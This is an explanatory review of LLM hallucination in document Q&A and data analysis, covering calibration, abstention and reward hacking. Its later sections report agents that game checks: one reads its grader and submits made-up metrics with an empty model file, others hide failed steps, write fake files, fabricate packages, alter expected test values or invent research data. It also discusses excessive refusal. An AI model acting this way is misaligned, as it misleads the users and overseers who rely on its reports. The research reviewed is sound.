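A log shows where a figure came from, but it is better if the model doesn't invent the figure at all. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how often models do so when given the documents. The study tested 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and processed 172 billion tokens, almost all of them input documents and questions.

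Most tests start from existing documents and have people or language models work out the right answers. Roig started with a database of made-up facts and used templates to turn it into documents. Roig therefore knew every right answer in advance and could score responses with a program, and no model could have seen the documents in training. Some questions asked for a fact in one document, and others required counting, adding or comparing across several. The rest were trap questions about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out. The missing June figure is an omitted detail of this kind.

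All 35 models read collections of 32,000 tokens, 26 also read collections of 128,000, and 11 also read collections of 200,000. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperature settings, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. The table shows some of the results, using each model's best temperature for each measure.

| Model | Found stated facts, 32,000 tokens | Invented answers to traps, 32,000 tokens | Invented answers to traps, 200,000 tokens |
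|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | Not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | Not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, the median model invented an answer to about a quarter of the traps, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. These rates apply only to trap questions. If 4% of a user's questions had no answer in the documents, a model that invented answers to a quarter of those would invent answers to 1% of all the user's questions.

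Longer collections made most models worse. Among the 11 models that Roig tested at every length, the median rate rose from 23.3% at 32,000 tokens to 41.0% at 200,000. No model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 were not among the 11, and one of them might have. The increase is a reason to give a model only the tables and results it needs to answer a data analysis question.

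Roig concludes that finding facts and resisting invention are separate abilities. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found stated facts about equally well, but Llama invented answers to traps almost 15 times as often. A test with only answerable questions would rate them as nearly equal. The two abilities still tended to go together in the best models, since all seven that invented answers to fewer than 10% of the traps found more than 91% of stated facts. Llama 4 Maverick, however, was good at finding facts but not at resisting invention.

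Model family mattered more than size. The Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters invented answers to 40% of the traps, the one with 70 billion to 50% and the one with 405 billion to 27%. All the models that invented answers to fewer than 10% came from other families. Roig infers that resistance to invention depends mainly on training, although the study didn't examine how developers had trained any of the models. Temperature mattered much less. A setting above zero led to fewer inventions in 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware, usually by a small margin, although many developers set it to zero to get more factual answers.

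Questions that required combining documents became especially hard as the collections grew. Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B answered 93.1% of them correctly at 32,000 tokens but only 60.7% at 200,000, where it still found 81.7% of single facts. The models had to count and add without code, so an agent that loads the records into a table might do better.

Roig wrote the study alone and works for the software vendor Kamiwaza AI, and nobody has repeated the study with a different method. Roig also chose each model's best temperature after seeing the results, so the rates are somewhat lower than a user should expect. The study included no closed commercial models.

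### Reproducing results with and without the published paper

For closed models, the closest evidence comes from agents that rerun published research. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) built SocSci-Repro-Bench from the data and code of 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. It has 221 tasks, such as reporting a coefficient to three decimal places. They ran the original code three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They also included ten tasks that can't be completed because some data are not public, and the right answer to these is "No Data".

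They removed titles, author names and other identifying details, blocked web access and ran each agent three times. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of tasks correctly, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex answered 62.1%. Both recognised all ten impossible tasks in every run, so with only data and code to work from, neither agent invented a result to fill a gap on those tasks.

Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test with the published paper in the folder.

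| | Claude Code | Claude Code with paper | Codex | Codex with paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 221 tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Ten impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 100% | 90.0% |

The paper raised overall accuracy slightly but made both agents worse at recognising impossible tasks. Over three runs of ten tasks, Claude Code gave 11 wrong answers out of 30 and Codex gave 3. The samples are small, but the drop for Claude Code is too large to dismiss. It happened even though Claude Code's standard instructions included answering "strictly based on replicated outputs", which is more evidence that an instruction alone is weak protection.

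One of the papers, on cheating in online surveys, analysed a German and a US sample, but only the German data are public. One task is to find the proportion of US respondents who cheated on at least one question. An agent with only the data has to answer "No Data", but an agent that also has the paper can look for the published proportion and report it as its own result. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents tended to do this.

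A copied figure of this kind would pass the check described above if the log included the paper, because the figure traces to a document in the session. But the agent is still wrong to present a published number as the result of a calculation that never ran. When the user asks for a reproduction, the check should therefore accept only identifiers that belong to executed code.

Copying may also explain part of the gain in accuracy. With the impossible tasks excluded, Claude Code's accuracy rose from about 93% to 96% and Codex's from about 60% to 64%. But the benchmark contains only results that match the published ones, so a number copied from the paper counts as correct. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the paper helped Codex work out how the files fit together, since the share of tasks it failed to complete fell from 17.8% to 12.2%. That share would also have fallen if Codex had copied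 answers from the paper after its code crashed.

Results on a second benchmark, CORE-Bench, raise a similar doubt. Both agents correctly answered every question about its 28 social science papers when the titles and authors were visible. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed the identifying details, accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude Code and 76.5% for Codex. The agents may have recognised some papers and recalled or looked up their results. Codex also failed to complete 16.7% of the tasks, up from none, so it may have answered some of the original questions without a successful run.

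In a final test, the agents again had the paper, along with instructions to try other defensible analyses and select the results closest to the published ones. Codex recognised 60% of the impossible tasks, down from 90% with the paper alone. Claude Code recognised 70%, compared with 63.3% with the paper alone, so there is no sign that the new instructions made it worse. Alizadeh and colleagues report a fall for Claude Code from 100% to 70%, but the 100% comes from the test without the paper.

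## Stating uncertainty and declining to answer

An agent that answers "No Data" to an impossible task does not invent a figure. Most questions about data are less clear-cut, and a model can often give a figure and indicate how far to trust it. Reports often conflate the statistical uncertainty of an estimate with the model's confidence in its own output.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statistical uncertainty arises because data are usually a sample. Suppose a shop has a file of 400 orders, and the user asks how much customers pay on average. One column gives prices before tax and another includes 20% tax. The prices before tax average 50, with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error, which measures how much the average varies from sample to sample, is 20/√400 = 1. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, from 48.0 to 52.0. Intervals calculated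 this way contain the true average in about 95% of samples.

But customers pay the price with tax, which averages 60, with an interval from 57.6 to 62.4. A model that uses the wrong column and reports "50 (95% interval 48.0 to 52.0)" has correctly calculated the interval for the wrong quantity. Increasing the sample to 40,000 orders narrows the interval to 49.8–50.2, which makes the wrong figure look even more certain.

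Small samples have a different problem, low statistical power. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose a new website raises the average order before tax from 50 to 51, and the shop compares 400 orders from before the change with 400 from after. The usual test would detect the rise only about 11% of the time, so the likely result is "no significant difference". A model misreads that result if it reports that the website had no effect, or if it claims an effect because the user is pressing for one.

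The standard error measures sampling uncertainty. It does not include uncertainty about the analysis itself, such as whether the model chose the right column or whether a join dropped some rows. A good answer therefore states both kinds of uncertainty: "Customers paid 60 on average (95% interval 57.6 to 62.4). This includes tax; without it, the average is 50."

### Ways to obtain a model's confidence

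Researchers use four main methods to put a number on a model's doubt:

- Token probabilities: multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If the model gives 48 a probability of 90% and then 317 a probability of 20%, the figure 48,317 gets 18%.
- Agreement: ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.
- Stated percentages: ask the model how sure it is.
- Words: convert phrases such as "likely" into probabilities.

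Token probability and agreement between repeated answers each have a weakness as measures of confidence in data analysis. Once the code has returned 50, the model will probably give that number a probability close to 1, even if the code used the wrong column. Repeating only the final answer has the same problem, so a test of agreement has to repeat the whole analysis. Even then, agreement would have given the medical agent's wrong count of eyes a confidence of 78%, because seven of the nine runs it planned itself produced that number.

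The confidence percentages that models state tend to be too high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

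Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the confidence in an answer, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and a model whose confidence is always 50% scores 0.25.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares groups of answers instead. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers:

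ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40, with a 25% chance of getting each one right. On average, it gets 70 right. Its scores depend on the confidence it states.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 70% for every answer | 0.21 | 0 |
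| 100% for known answers, 25% for guesses | 0.075 | 0 |

A model that says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The Brier score reflects this weakness, but ECE does not. Many researchers also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, for both models that state a single percentage, and 0.93 for the model that separates known answers from guesses.

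Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared several sources of confidence for GPT-4o on two sets of mathematics questions and one set of medical questions. They also recalibrated each source with isotonic regression, which uses questions with known answers to estimate how often the model is right at each level of confidence.

| Source of GPT-4o's confidence | Average ECE | After recalibration |
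|---|---|---|
| Words, with values fitted to the model | 0.131 | 0.028 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.124 | 0.040 |
| Agreement among five answers (Deg) | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| Spread of meanings among five answers (semantic entropy) | 0.672 | 0.050 |

Recalibration gave even the worst source a low expected calibration error, but that doesn't show that any of the sources can be used to pick out wrong answers. Recalibration also requires similar questions with known answers, which someone analysing a new data set rarely has.

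### What a model means by "likely"

Users mostly see a model's uncertainty expressed in words. Duan and colleagues collected human interpretations of 115 phrases from psychological studies, then worked out which value for each phrase best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right.

| Phrase | Value for people | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
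| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

By these values, a reader should trust GPT-4o more when it writes "I think" than when it writes "very likely". The individual values are probably unreliable, though. The 0 for "likely" would mean that answers with that word were never right. "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" share exactly the same value, which suggests there were too few examples to tell them apart. There is better evidence for the general mismatch between the human and fitted values. On school mathematics problems, the human values predicted GPT-4o's correctness worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41. The fitted values raised the AUROC to about 0.6, which is still weak.

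Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether models can put statistical uncertainty into words. They gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates, like those a forecasting program might produce for the chance of a flood next year. For each set, the model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The score, from 0 to 1, shows whether stronger phrases went with higher values, and it falls if the model leaves some phrases unused.

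GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model exceeded 0.40 for certainty. The models mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how spread out the estimates were. Supplying the correct summary statistics didn't help, so the models had trouble choosing the words, not doing the arithmetic.

The low certainty scores partly reflect how the researchers defined certainty. They used a parameter that works like a sample size, but at the same value, estimates around 5% are only about half as spread out as those around 45%. When they used the variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Even the most spread-out sets had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so a model had little reason to call any of them "completely uncertain", yet it lost points for not using the phrase. Users are better off asking for the interval itself, since "somewhat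 certain" could describe either 48.0–52.0 or 40–60.

### Training a model to hedge accurately

Developers can also train a model to use words that match its uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had each model answer each of 5,654 questions ten times. For each answer, they estimated the share of the model's other answers that did not contradict it, and used that share as the model's confidence. They then added a matching phrase to the answer, such as "possible" for confidence between 40% and 55%, "very likely" between 80% and 90%, and "certain" above 90%, and trained the model on its own hedged answers. The method needs no answer key because it trains the model to express how consistent its answers are, not to answer more accurately.

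A score of 1 means the wording matched this consistency perfectly, and 0.5 means the two were unrelated. OLMo2 13B, a small open model, scored 0.52 on questions about little-known facts. Asking it to express uncertainty raised the score to 0.58, and training raised it to 0.78. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

This property, which Eikema and colleagues call faithfulness, differs from calibration. A model that always gives the same wrong answer and calls it certain is faithful but not calibrated. An agent that always picks the column without tax would therefore learn to state the wrong average with full confidence.

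A faithful answer can also be of little use, and less clear than "I don't know." When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. It described more than half of its answers to the little-known questions as impossible or almost impossible.

### When declining to answer pays

The model in the earlier example knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. It could instead decline 32 of the 40 uncertain questions and, because it judges its own knowledge imperfectly, 4 that it knows. It would then get 58 right (56 known answers and 2 of the 8 remaining guesses) and 6 wrong.

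| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 |
| Decline 32 uncertain, 4 known | 58 | 6 | 36 | 91% | 52 |
| Decline 32 uncertain, 20 known | 42 | 6 | 52 | 88% | 36 |

Declining 36 questions removes 24 wrong answers but also 12 right ones, 8 of which would have been lucky guesses. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. If the model had declined only uncertain questions, the threshold would have been a third, as usual for a guess with a 25% chance of being right. Mistaken refusals raise it to half. In the last row, they outweigh the benefit of declining, even though the model still makes only 6 errors.

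### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, applied this kind of scoring to 36 models in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The benchmark has 6,000 difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software, which the models answer from memory, without tools. The prompt tells the model to admit when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer" (as quoted in *Beyond Confidence*, 2026).

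The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as in the last column above. Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

This rate can be misleading on its own, because a model can lower it by declining questions it could have answered correctly. In the worked example, the rate falls from 100% to 14% when the model declines 36 questions and to 10% when it declines 52, but declining 52 gives the worst main score of the three strategies. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that had presumably declined nearly every question.

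When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5, with a high level of reasoning, got 39% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33, while GPT-5.5 scored only 20 despite having the highest accuracy, 57%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43. But Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right, so it must have got about 24% wrong, which is nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right. Its high score comes more from its accuracy than from declining to answer questions it would get wrong.

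A revised version followed in October 2026. It omits questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results put Gemini 4 Carbon first. The published scores imply roughly the following shares for that model and Claude Fable 5.1:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
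| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

The two models resemble the first two strategies in the worked example. Claude Fable 5.1 would be the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer were less than about half the benefit of a right one. Otherwise, Gemini 4 Carbon would be better.

Smaller models can also learn to decline. *Jais 3* (2026), the developers' own report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a test of short factual questions in English and Arabic. When the six Jais models didn't answer correctly, they mostly declined to answer, while most of the open models and two of the three leading commercial models in the comparison usually gave a wrong answer.

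### Reasoning and missing information

The questions in AA-Omniscience all have answers, unlike the question about second-quarter revenue when June's figures are missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that nobody could answer definitively. Some had false premises or no known answer, and others lacked a necessary detail. For example, one user gives a dog's prescribed dose as 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The researchers created more such questions by deleting the information before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

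One comparison, meant to isolate the effect of reasoning training, tested two open reasoning models against the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even on mathematics and science, the fields their training emphasised. They often made up information that was missing from the questions. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers to normal questions more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

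The reasoning text often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 follow-up, likewise reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but don't state this in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training reward, which favours definite answers. They found some support for this in Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The models abstained less after the stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. On questions with missing details, abstention had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the models learned from example answers, perhaps because few of the examples lacked information.

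These results don't show that reasoning always has this effect. The two reasoning models are early ones, o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort, and the Jais models readily declined to answer even when they reasoned at length. The language model that judged whether an answer was an abstention agreed with people only 88% of the time. But the findings suggest that a model can perform better on solvable problems and still fail to detect that a month of data is missing.

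### Instructions to admit uncertainty

One can test whether an instruction changes a model's claims or only its wording by removing the hedges and comparing what is left. "Second-quarter revenue was approximately 340, although the exact figure may differ" still makes the same ungrounded claim as "340". An answer such as "June is missing, so there is no second-quarter total" changes the claim, because it reports the missing data instead of giving a figure.

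Asking a model to hedge seems to change mainly its wording. When Eikema and colleagues asked OLMo2 13B to express uncertainty, its accuracy on little-known facts rose only from 23.6% to 24.9%, and its hedges were only weakly related to how consistent its answers were. The model correctly named Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else*, but added that it was unsure whether he had shared the credit. For *Two of Us*, it named a director "according to IMDb", although it had no search tool.

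Asking a model to decline can reduce how often it answers questions it shouldn't. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described situations in which a model should not answer. The prompt made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without many more mistaken refusals. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain was enough to stop GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering any question they should have declined. But both models also declined 10% of the answerable questions, which is only a few questions in a test this small.

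An instruction can therefore make a model more cautious, but it doesn't necessarily improve the model's judgement of what it knows. GPT-5's 81% hallucination rate came from a test in which it was instructed to prefer admitting ignorance to giving a wrong answer. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that their prompt fixes the underlying failure to reason about uncertainty.

### Excessive caution and partial answers

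Declining to answer can reduce hallucinations, but a model that declines too often leaves the user to do the work. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. Three other models, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of all questions or more. *KGHaluBench* treats this as excessive, but establishing that would also require knowing how many of the declined questions the models could have answered correctly.

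The usual reply to this objection is that a model rarely has to choose between a full answer and none. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model tells the user where to find reliable information. In data analysis, a model can often do more, such as telling the dog's owner to multiply the weight in kilograms by 5, or giving the shop the average both with and without tax. In the worked example, the cautious model declined 36 questions and lost 12 right answers. If it gave 36 partial answers instead, each worth a third of a full one, they would make up for the whole loss.

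That value is an assumption, and the benchmarks do little to test it. AA-Omniscience gives a partly correct answer no more credit than a refusal. AbstentionBench counts partial answers as abstentions, but it also counts answers that only express uncertainty or add caveats. A response that mentions the missing June figure and then gives "roughly 340" could therefore count as an abstention even though the total is invented.

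## How scoring can lead agents to invent results

Training a model on a score that counts "roughly 340" as an abstention would encourage it to invent totals. Agents have more ways than chatbots to earn undeserved credit, because they can also create files, change data and read the program that checks their work.

### What counts as reward hacking

Let π stand for a model's behaviour across many tasks, M(π) for the average reward that a grader gives it, and V(π) for the average value of its work to the user. A change in behaviour from π to π′ is reward hacking if

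M(π′) > M(π) and V(π′) < V(π)

In reward hacking, the measured reward rises while the intended reward falls. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) adopts a definition of this kind from Skalse and colleagues.

Suppose June's data is missing and a grader gives one point to any answer that contains a second-quarter total. "340, up 13%" scores 1 and "June is missing, so there is no total" scores 0, although only the second answer is useful. A model that switches from the honest answer to the invented one has hacked the reward. A mistake that loses a point, such as miscalculating the growth for April and May, is not reward hacking because it lowers both the score and the value of the work.

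A model can learn reward hacking in training. If it earned points for invented totals, it may keep inventing them for users, even when nobody is grading it and it has no information about a grader.

An agent can also hack a score during a single task, while its weights stay fixed, by exploiting a weakness in a check. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent running on DeepSeek-R1-Zero that had to train a classifier in five steps and report three measures of its accuracy. The agent read the program that would check its submission and found that it tested only whether the report contained three numbers and whether a model file existed. The agent made up three plausible numbers, saved an empty file and passed. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

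### When inventing a result pays

A simple model shows which scoring rules encourage invention. Suppose an agent can't obtain a result. If it invents one, it earns 1 when the grader doesn't notice and loses c when the grader does, which happens with probability d. If it reports the failure honestly, it earns h. Inventing pays on average when

(1 − d) − d·c > h

or, rearranged, when d < (1 − h)/(1 + c).

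| Cost if detected, c | Credit for an honest report, h | Inventing stops paying at d = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

If a grader doesn't penalize invented results or give credit for honest reports, it would have to catch every invention to remove the incentive to invent. With a penalty equal to full credit, it would have to catch 50% of them. Either giving half credit for an honest report or tripling the penalty would lower that to 25%.

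A grader that checks only whether the total and the growth rate agree will never detect that "340, up 13%" was invented for the missing June figure, so d = 0. Suppose instead that the grader compares one answer in five with the log of executed code and always recognises an invented total when it does, so d = 0.2. With c = 1 and h = 0.5, inventing a total scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, which is more than the 0.5 for honesty. If the grader checks one answer in three, the average score for inventing falls to about 0.33, which is less than the score for honesty.

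However, giving credit for reporting failure can create an incentive to claim falsely that data are missing. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a solvable question correctly, and the grader catches every error. Trying to answer earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while falsely claiming that the data are missing earns 0.5. The grader therefore has to confirm that the data are missing before giving credit, which is easy for an empty cell in a table and harder for a failed web search.

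An agent can learn to invent results without doing this calculation, because training makes the behaviour that scores higher on average more likely, provided the model tries it often enough for the algorithm to reinforce it. The calculation leaves out effort, which matters when honest work is possible but slow.

### Is a made-up citation reward hacking?

Kalai and colleagues proved that models produce false statements even before reward training, so not every hallucination can be reward hacking. It is harder to settle whether later training turns hallucination into reward hacking. Naboulsi studied this question with fake citations, because an answer that cites invented sources looks as well supported as one that cites real ones until someone checks. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and main analyses before querying any model.

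The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third were about well-known sources, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. The 12 open models came from three series. Each series had a base model, which was pretrained only, and three versions from successive stages of later training. Each model answered every question under several prompts, including a plain one and one that asked for at least two citations. The table gives the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

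| Models | Plain question | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

When the prompt asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources, the further-trained models' rate rose to only about 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. The base models rarely cited anything, and one included a citation in only 5% of its answers, so their low rates don't show that they were careful. Qwen2.5-72B, a fourth base model that Naboulsi added later, behaved like the further-trained models, and its rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations.

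This is arguably reward hacking. Naboulsi trained a simple program to compare answers by visible features of their citations, such as number and format, without checking whether the sources existed. It rated the fully trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. A grader that only counts sources would therefore reward the models that fabricate more, but the experiment doesn't show that any developer used such a grader.

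The case against blaming the reward is at least as strong. Training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that obeys a request for sources without being able to look any up will invent some, whatever the reward was. Naboulsi had predicted that training would raise fabrication most for obscure sources, where a model can rarely recall the right citation and has most to gain from inventing one. The fabrication rate for obscure sources rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, but it rose about as steeply for well-known ones. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three models, which raised that chance to 83%, and the predicted pattern still didn't appear.

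Most of the increase also came in the first stage after pretraining, when models learn by imitating example answers and have no reward to hack. The imitation may have taught the models what a well-sourced answer looks like, much as Li and Liu's training taught a model what a financial summary looks like.

Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven", and proof would require changing the reward during training and comparing the resulting models. The rates are approximate. A language model with web search judged the citations that databases couldn't confirm, and the whole procedure found 78% of the citations Naboulsi had labelled as fabricated. The judge's verdicts also became harsher partway through the study. The differences between prompts are more reliable, because they remained large under both ways Naboulsi processed the verdicts.

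### Agents that conceal a failed step

An agent with a missing file or a broken tool can't complete its task honestly, which is the situation the incentive model describes. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 11 models 200 tasks of this kind, in fields such as medicine, economics and law. The instructions didn't encourage deception. The table shows how often the agents deceived the user.

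| Situation | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't open the file | Answered anyway | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file lacks the information | Answered anyway | 76% | 55–90% |
| It can't open the file, but a similar one is nearby | Used the other file | 54% | 3–90% |
| It can't download the file | Didn't report the failure | 72% | 30–98% |
| It can't download the file | Wrote a fake file | 22% | 5–43% |
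| The file doesn't exist | Wrote a fake file | 45% | 0–70% |

Some agents invented figures right after their own code had shown there was nothing to report. In one case, an agent couldn't find a company's Scope 3 emissions, the greenhouse gases released by its suppliers and customers, so it made up a specific number and a plausible explanation. Others made up entire medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested file names and then analysed them. Figures from such an analysis trace back to a file in the session, so a check like Solatorio's would need to record who created each file.

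Ordinary instructions about answer format made the problem worse. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which left no obvious place to report a failure. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of failures that agents concealed in the first two situations fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, but they still concealed between 25% and 50% of failures.

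These rates are for deliberately broken tasks and for models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 judged the answers and was also one of the models tested. Guo and colleagues show that agents conceal failures. They suggest that this happens because training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, but they didn't test this explanation.

Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, observed a similar fault in agents that set up software so its tests can run. Matter built software projects that needed a package the agents couldn't obtain, such as one on a private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute for the package or changed the tests, so every pass showed that the agent had done one or the other. Writing a substitute is like adding a made-up June entry to the table in the data analysis example so that a program can calculate the quarter.

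One agent needed a secret key to reproduce a security signature. It searched for the key, tried to guess it, then made one up and changed the expected signature in the test to match. The agent's software usually marked such inventions as successful setups.

In one of the two existing systems that Matter tested, all 16 runs without a rule against substitutes ended with an invented package. An explicit rule in the prompt reduced this to 15 of 24 runs, but some agents quoted the rule and then broke it. One wrote that creating the package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

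### Invented data in automated research

Systems that carry out a whole research project have even more opportunity to replace missing or inconvenient data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a task invented so that no model could know it from training. The systems had to develop a method for deciding whether sequences of coloured shapes satisfied a hidden rule.

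To check whether the systems used test labels in training, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of those labels. Even a perfect method would then match only about 80% or 70% of them, so a clearly higher score would suggest cheating. They found no sign of this. But in one of its 20 runs, Agent Laboratory scored 71% where the limit was 70%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run, it created its own data set and gave faster training or prototyping as the reason in its log. It disclosed neither change in the resulting papers. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented data in five runs and sometimes did not disclose this in its papers.

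It isn't clear whether this was reward hacking. Agent Laboratory's run with invented data reported an accuracy of 66%, which was below the 70% limit and lower than in three of the four other runs under the same conditions, so inventing data didn't produce an unusually good result. Luo and colleagues think that the systems' internal feedback favours quick ways to get high scores, which fits the runs of The AI Scientist v2 that used partial or invented data and scored above the limit. In either case, the reported accuracies were real output from code that ran, so a check that only compared the paper's numbers with that output would have passed them.

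Shah presented the study at a conference in May 2026. *Science* reported that both systems made up data, according to the opening of its article, reposted by Library Learning Space (2026). NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* also quotes the developers. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, took the findings seriously but pointed out that such systems come with warnings that people must supervise every stage. Jeff Clune, an AI scientist at the University of British Columbia, likewise said that nobody was advising researchers to publish the output unchanged. These warnings help only if the supervisor looks beyond the finished paper, because the invented data set didn't appear there.

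### When shortcuts become more common

The agents in these tests often had no honest way to succeed. Thaman instead studied tasks that agents could complete properly but that also offered shortcuts, such as a folder containing the answers or a check that was easy to satisfy. The tasks included preparing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Thaman recomputed the results with a separate program and checked each agent's command log for shortcuts.

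| Model | Completed the task | Took a shortcut, standard tasks | Took a shortcut, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

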